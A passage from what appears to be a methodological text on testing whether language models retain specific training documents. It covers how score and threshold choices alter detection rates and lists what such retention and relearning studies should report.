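The choice of score and threshold can change the main result several-fold. In the study by Banaei and colleagues, the detection rate for single insertions is 3.8 per cent at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. At the same false-positive rate, it rises to 8.8 per cent with a score that also allows for the noise in each document's tokens, and to 31.4 per cent if each group of documents also has its own threshold. The researchers disclose that they had planned neither change in advance. Readers need to know how each study set its score and threshold to tell whether different results reflect a difference between the models or only a difference in the rules.

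Anyone who publishes a retention test should therefore state:

- which document and checkpoint the claim is about, whether it concerns text, probability, content or behaviour, and whether it applies to one document or to an average over many
- the copy count, the training steps at which the copies appeared, the learning rate at those steps, and the method of searching for near-duplicates and paraphrases
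- the exact model version, including any post-training, along with the software, prompts, prefix and suffix lengths, decoding settings, number of samples and rule for a match
- the source and number of the controls, any that the tester removed and why, and every way in which the twin's training differed, including its seed and data order
- the score, the threshold, the false-positive rate and the number of documents tested, with a note of which choices came before the tester saw any scores
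- the results for the document, the controls and the twin at every checkpoint, including failed tests, with their uncertainty
- for a negative result, the smallest effect that the test would usually have detected
- for a relearning test, the training text, learning rate and number of updates, the gap between the models at the start, and their performance on other text afterwards.

To claim that a model has returned to its twin's level, a tester also needs to define how close counts as equal. Zhou set this margin in advance, as a maximum distance of 0.03 between the two models' answer probabilities on a standard scale. But models with the same history and different random seeds later turned out to be at least 0.040 apart on average, so even they would have failed. A tester should measure the difference between seeds before choosing the margin.

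Publishing the log-probability of every token, as Banaei and colleagues plan to do, also helps because other researchers can then try a different score, threshold or set of controls without running the models again.
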